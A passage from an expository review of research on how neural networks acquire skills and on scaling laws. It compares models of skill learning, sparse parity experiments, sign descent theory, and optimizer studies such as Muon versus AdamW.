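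A larger obstacle is that someone has to know the skills before dividing the network among them. That was easy for x² and y², but nobody has a list of the skills in language. Liu and colleagues mention a promising approach called gradient routing, which restricts which parameters each piece of data can change, but researchers had not yet scaled it up to language models.

### Skills that depend on one another

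In the models so far, a rare skill is learned late because more frequent skills take up the update. A skill may also be learned late because it builds on others. To study this, Liu and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on strings of 32 bits. It had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The third task is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can combine the first two answers. The network began to improve on it just after reaching perfect accuracy on the other two.

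Competition could also explain this result, since a parity of four bits gives a weaker gradient at first than a parity of two. As a control, the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally complex but unrelated to the first two tasks, and the network learned it much later. This is good evidence that the original network made some use of the first two skills, though it doesn't show how.

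To represent dependence in the Resource model, Liu and colleagues multiply the third skill's rate of improvement by a gating factor:

B = (1 − u_1)^γ × (1 − u_2)^γ

The factor is meant to stay near zero until both prerequisites are nearly complete. The paper gives γ = 0.01, which cannot do this because B would already be 0.91 when each prerequisite was only 1% complete. The value is probably a misprint, since a large exponent such as 100 would produce the intended delay. Other gates can represent a skill that needs only one of several prerequisites. Dependence can also override frequency. In one simulated chain of three skills, the model learned the skills in chain order even though the first was the rarest and the last the most frequent.

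Removing the prerequisites is a more direct test than watching the order of learning. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extended multitask sparse parity so that several control bits could be on at once. When they were, the answer was the parity of all the corresponding task bits. The main experiment used four simple tasks of four bits each and a composite task that used all 16 bits. When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, mostly within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they had seen five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on all five tasks.

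Those networks had two hidden layers, so they could compute the four simple parities in the first and combine them in the second. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite task, though more slowly, so this two-stage mechanism can't be the whole explanation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether the effects are as strong on real tasks.

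The evidence from language models is weaker. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues, a separate group, tracked 53 simple and 38 composite tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both.

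The order in which tasks reached 80% accuracy was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. When the researchers measured each task against the model's own best performance on it, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. The results fit the idea that models build skills from parts, but a composite task is usually harder than its components and would tend to come later anyway. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far apart to show whether one skill starts just as another finishes.

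Networks don't always learn prerequisites first, even in artificial tasks. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained networks on a hierarchy of parity tasks in which each dependent task used the output of another. The networks learned the prerequisites first when the dependent tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their prerequisites. When the dependent tasks were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of them before their prerequisites, apparently by finding a direct solution.

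The gated equation rules this out, because a closed gate stops a skill from improving no matter how frequent the skill is. Minniti and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, in which the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. A prerequisite then makes a skill easier to learn, but the network can learn the skill without it. They tested the rule on small, controlled tasks but not on language models.

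### Limits stated in the 2025 paper

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe only the loss on training data. The models cannot represent overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones, so their predictions apply to new data only when the loss on that data is close to the training loss.

The losses in the Geometry model are also convex, meaning roughly that they are shaped like a single bowl. Real networks can spend a long time on a plateau before their loss falls. This difference caused a problem in the control experiment with the unrelated parity task. A fixed frequency of 0.0045 for that task matched the network's learning curve only for the first 2,000 steps, and the researchers had to raise it to 0.08 by hand to match the faster improvement afterwards.

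The paper does not give a method for finding the skills in real data, and its models assume that each example requires exactly one skill. The 2023 results for individual tokens had already cast doubt on that assumption.

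## What the 2025 models predict, and how the predictions fared

The Domino model and the quantization model make the same prediction about network size but different predictions about training time. In both, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, so the size exponent is a − 1.

In the quantization model, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, which gives a step exponent of (a − 1)/a. In the Domino model, each skill takes as long as the one before it, however rare it is. S steps are then enough for a number of skills proportional to S, and the loss falls as S^(-(a-1)). The step exponent is therefore a − 1, the same as the size exponent. (Liu and colleagues swap the labels of the two step exponents in their derivation, but the argument shows which is which.)

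| | Size exponent | Step or data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, a = 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Domino model, a = 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Only the last column tests the models, because the value of a comes from the size exponent. Liu and colleagues think equal exponents match published results better, though they don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. The support for this view is weak, because the original fit is closer to the quantization model and the refit of the same experiments is closer to the Domino model.

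In the Resource model, the step exponent is a − 1 without waste, even when neighboring skills improve together, but any waste eventually lowers it to (a − 1)/a. Liu and colleagues don't work out where the change happens, but it follows from their formula for learning time. With a = 1.34, an endless list of skills and N0 = 0.1, the wasted time overtakes the useful time at a rank of about 900. With N0 = 0.01, that rank rises to several hundred thousand. Measured exponents between the two predictions would therefore be compatible with the Resource model.

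### Scaling in the Geometry model

Liu and colleagues measured both exponents in simulations of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills. They varied the number of parameters and the frequency exponent a, and trained for up to 100,000 steps with SignGD or Adam. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters up to about 250, and dropped abruptly at around 600. The size exponent was consistently larger than a − 1.

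At a = 1, the exponent was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's. This value of a matters because word frequencies roughly follow it (Zipf's law). Liu and colleagues say the quantization and Domino models would instead give an exponent of 0.

But zero is the limit for an endless list of skills, and the simulation had 1,000. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose a network learns the n most frequent skills and nothing else, as in the quantization model. At a = 1, its remaining loss is proportional to

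1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/1000 ≈ ln(1000/n)

The local exponent, meaning the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes, is 1/ln(1000/n). It is 0.22 at n = 10, 0.33 at n = 50 and 0.43 at n = 100, and the average slope from 10 to 250 is 0.37. Ending the list at 1,000 skills therefore produces an exponent of about a third without any overlap between skills. The exponent also depends on the length of the list, and with a million skills it would be only 0.10 at n = 50. The match with Chinchilla is not evidence for the Geometry model over the quantization model.

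The cutoff matters less when a is larger. At a = 2, it raises the slope at n = 50 only from 1 to 1.05. The simulations with large a are therefore a better guide to the step exponent, and in those simulations the exponents under SignGD agreed well with the Domino model's a − 1. Adam gave smaller exponents than SignGD. The Domino model seems to be a fair simplification of the Geometry model under SignGD, but this is not yet evidence about real networks.

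### Sparse parity with four settings of Adam

For a test on real networks, Liu and colleagues again used multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks. They trained the networks with four settings of Adam, which differed in how long past gradients and their squares affect the updates. One setting, which used only the current gradient, was SignGD. They measured the step exponent between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and the size exponent after 100,000 steps.

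Both exponents depended on the setting. A short memory for squared gradients, for example, gave a consistently lower size exponent than the usual long memory. No setting matched the Domino model's predictions precisely. With the best-performing settings, both exponents tended to fall between (a − 1)/a and a − 1.

This result falls between the two models' predictions for training steps, but it doesn't match either model for size, where both predict a − 1. The step exponent of 0.45 measured on the same task in 2023 fits neither model, since at a = 1.4 even the Domino model predicts only 0.40. With so few subtasks, the measured slope depends on which part of the curve the researchers fit, so this task can't determine the exponent. It does show that the optimizer matters, which the quantization model leaves out.

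### What theorists have proved about sign descent

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a much simpler language model that predicts each token from only the previous one. They assumed that token frequencies follow a power law with exponent a and that the model minimizes squared error. For gradient descent with a above 1, they proved that the loss falls with an exponent of 1 − 1/a, which equals the quantization model's step exponent, (a − 1)/a. The reason is also the same, since the model learns about each token at a rate proportional to its frequency.

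Their result for sign descent, which is SignGD on the full dataset, doesn't support the Domino model. For any a above 1/2, the number of steps needed grows as the square root of the vocabulary size. With time measured in units of that square root, the loss eventually falls as the inverse square of time. The exponent is therefore 2 regardless of a, and the frequencies affect only the constant. (This describes separate runs, each with a step size suited to its length.)

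The Domino model doesn't apply here because each parameter in the bigram model belongs to a single previous token, so parameters for different tokens change in parallel, as in the four-term example without shared parameters. Kunstner and Bach's theorem therefore supports the claim that the Domino effect requires shared parameters, but it doesn't test the exponent a − 1.

When frequencies follow Zipf's law with a = 1 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the theorem also implies that removing 90% of the reducible loss takes roughly 5,700 steps of gradient descent but only about 210 of sign descent. The predictions were close to the measured curves for a bigram model of real web text.

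Kim, Song and Yun (2026) come closer to the conditions of the Geometry model in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, because each of their parameters responds to a random mixture of features. They found that a step exponent of x under SGD becomes 2x/(2 − x) under SignGD. The paper is not about skills, but if we treat each feature as a skill of equal size, then x = (a − 1)/a and the SignGD exponent is 2(a − 1)/(a + 1). At a = 1.34 this is 0.29, which is between the quantization and Domino values.

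The difference from the Domino value comes from what the optimizer divides the gradient by. Kim and colleagues use one example per step, so the gradient is proportional to the prediction error on that example, whose typical size is the square root of the loss. Discarding the gradient's size therefore amounts to dividing by that square root. The Resource model divides by the combined strength of all the skills' gradients, which shrinks faster during training, so learning speeds up more.

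SignGD makes faster progress than SGD, but its steps don't shrink near the solution, so at a constant learning rate, noise sets a lower limit on the loss. Reducing that limit requires a smaller learning rate. For equal-size skills, the smaller learning rate cancels SignGD's advantage when both optimizers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and training steps. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training restores some of the advantage.

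Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, analyzed the case in which the training answers contain random noise and each feature has its own parameter. When their result is translated to equal-size skills in the same way, the data exponent is (a − 1)/a for both optimizers. SignGD has a larger exponent only if the rarer skills are also the larger ones. But it can use bigger batches than SGD. With equal-size skills, its batch size can grow as the square root of the amount of data without harming the result, so 100 times as much data needs only 10 times as many steps. At a = 1.34, the loss has a data exponent of 0.25 and a step exponent of 0.51. The comparison with Chinchilla treats these two exponents as interchangeable, which is valid only if the batch size is fixed.

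### Optimizers in language models

The gains from a better optimizer would grow with scale if it changes the step exponent, and would be a fixed factor if it changes only the constant. Much of the recent evidence concerns Muon, an optimizer that applies a matrix version of the sign operation. Researchers usually compare it with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

Reports conflict on how much Muon improves on AdamW. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), one group found that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the computation, while another found that its speed-up shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In one set of experiments surveyed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Muon and a related optimizer, Shampoo, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but all three had nearly the same exponent for computation,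 about 0.05.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports contrary evidence. The fitted data exponent was 0.28 for AdamW and 0.21 for Muon, and the fitted size exponent was 0.16 for AdamW and 0.19 for Muon. However, the estimated loss at unlimited size and data also differed, at 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon. This loss should depend on the text and not on the optimizer, so the difference suggests that the fits didn't estimate the constants precisely. An error in this loss would also make the exponents inaccurate.

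*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports tighter and more stable fits for five optimizers, including AdamW and Muon. According to Wang's *Coupled Scaling* (2026), the method gives every optimizer AdamW's exponents and lets the optimizers differ only in how efficiently they use each resource. Liu and Gore likewise judge that Muon changes the constant but leaves the exponent similar.

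On balance, the evidence favors a fixed factor. But it comes from comparing optimizers that all rescale the gradient in some way, whereas the quantization and Domino models' predictions differ for plain SGD and SignGD. A similar exponent for AdamW and Muon is compatible with either model.

### Accounts that do without skill frequencies

Three studies from 2026 derive or observe scaling without a list of skills. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the step exponent to the softmax function, which language models use to turn token scores into probabilities. Three of its four authors, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore, also worked on "Physics of Skill Learning".

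A peaked distribution gives most of the probability to a few tokens, and softmax can produce one only if the scores differ widely. Let z be the typical spread of the scores. Once z is large, but still well below its target, the loss is proportional to 1/z and its gradient to 1/z². Gradient descent then gives

dz/dt ∝ 1/z², so z ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(-1/3)

Progress is slow because the gradient shrinks as the scores grow. The exponent is 1/3 regardless of the skill frequencies. Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so it is proportional to the number of steps only if the learning rate is constant.

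In saved checkpoints of Pythia models, the later part of training fitted this law well. When Liu and Gore left the exponent free for four of the models, they found values between 0.31 and 0.37. Models from the Olmo family behaved similarly. In Pythia, the scores eventually stopped spreading, but the loss continued to fall at the same rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, but they have no derivation for that phase.

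The one-third law also conflicts with the mechanism behind the Domino model. The law assumes that Adam, on average, follows the gradient and slows down as the gradient shrinks, whereas the Domino model assumes full steps throughout. With full steps, z would grow in proportion to t and the loss would fall as 1/t instead of t^(-1/3). Liu, Liu and colleagues justify the law's assumption about Adam by its agreement with experiments and leave explaining it to future work.

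Chinchilla's two data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3, and the Domino model's 0.34 is almost 1/3. The one-third law has the advantage of needing no adjustable a. A more decisive test would be to train the same network on datasets with different skill frequencies, which would change the step exponent according to the Domino model but not according to the one-third law.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Both declines roughly follow power laws.

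With P training tokens, random fluctuations in the observed correlations have a size of about P^(-1/2). A model can learn to use distant tokens only if their correlation stands out from these fluctuations, so more data allows it to use a longer context. The remaining loss is the uncertainty that a context of that length leaves. Putting the two power laws together gives

data exponent = uncertainty exponent / (2 × correlation exponent)

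The formula has no adjustable constants. Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models from scratch on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and the measured exponents agreed well with the predictions. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of whatever context it can exploit, which they expect of deep networks but not shallow ones.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether scaling needs power laws in the data. They trained two-layer language models on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. Neither the points nor the steps between them had power-law frequencies. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 1.03 for model size and an exponent of about 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for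 model size and 24 times for data.

This shows that scaling doesn't require power-law frequencies. Frequencies could still matter in language, where the exponents are much smaller. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on simplified versions of real text, the size exponent changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The change in the size exponent is hard to reconcile with the idea that the data affects only the constants.

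Liu and Gore suggest that these accounts might be reconciled if they apply to different stages of training. On this view, a model's predictions are fairly flat early on, softmax has little effect on the exponent, and the statistics of the data determine it. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory gives data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which Liu and Gore say agree with early training. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. Ten times as much data would leave 65% to 72% of the reducible loss in the early stage but only 46% in the later one. Liu and Gore do not settle what determines which regime applies.

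### Two practical trials

Liu and colleagues also tested two changes to training that their models suggested. The first concerned grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. They trained a small three-layer network to add numbers modulo 59, using 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. After 10,000 steps without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), SignGD reached about 90% accuracy on the test examples, while Adam stayed near zero. SignGD also generalized faster than Adam with weight decay.

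Liu and colleagues think this probably happens because Adam's long memory of past gradients keeps its steps small after the gradients have shrunk. But both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.001, so Adam might have done better with a larger one. The result also doesn't test the three models, which describe only the training loss.

The second trial used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Since rare skills are learned late, their loss should be higher at any given time. Liu and colleagues therefore used high loss as a sign of rarity and multiplied each token's loss by the loss itself, which gives difficult tokens more influence. They did this for the first part of a 10,000-step run on web text and then returned to the ordinary loss. Weighting the first 2,000 steps worked best, while weighting for longer reduced the gain or slowed training.

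Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noisy tokens, which remain unpredictable throughout training and so keep getting extra weight. None of the three models includes such tokens, so none predicted it. The best period for weighting also coincided with the 2,000-step warm-up, when the learning rate rose to its maximum, so the benefit may have more to do with the start of training than with rare skills. Liu and colleagues measured the improvement in overall loss, and without a list of the model's skills they couldn't check whether it learned the rare ones sooner.
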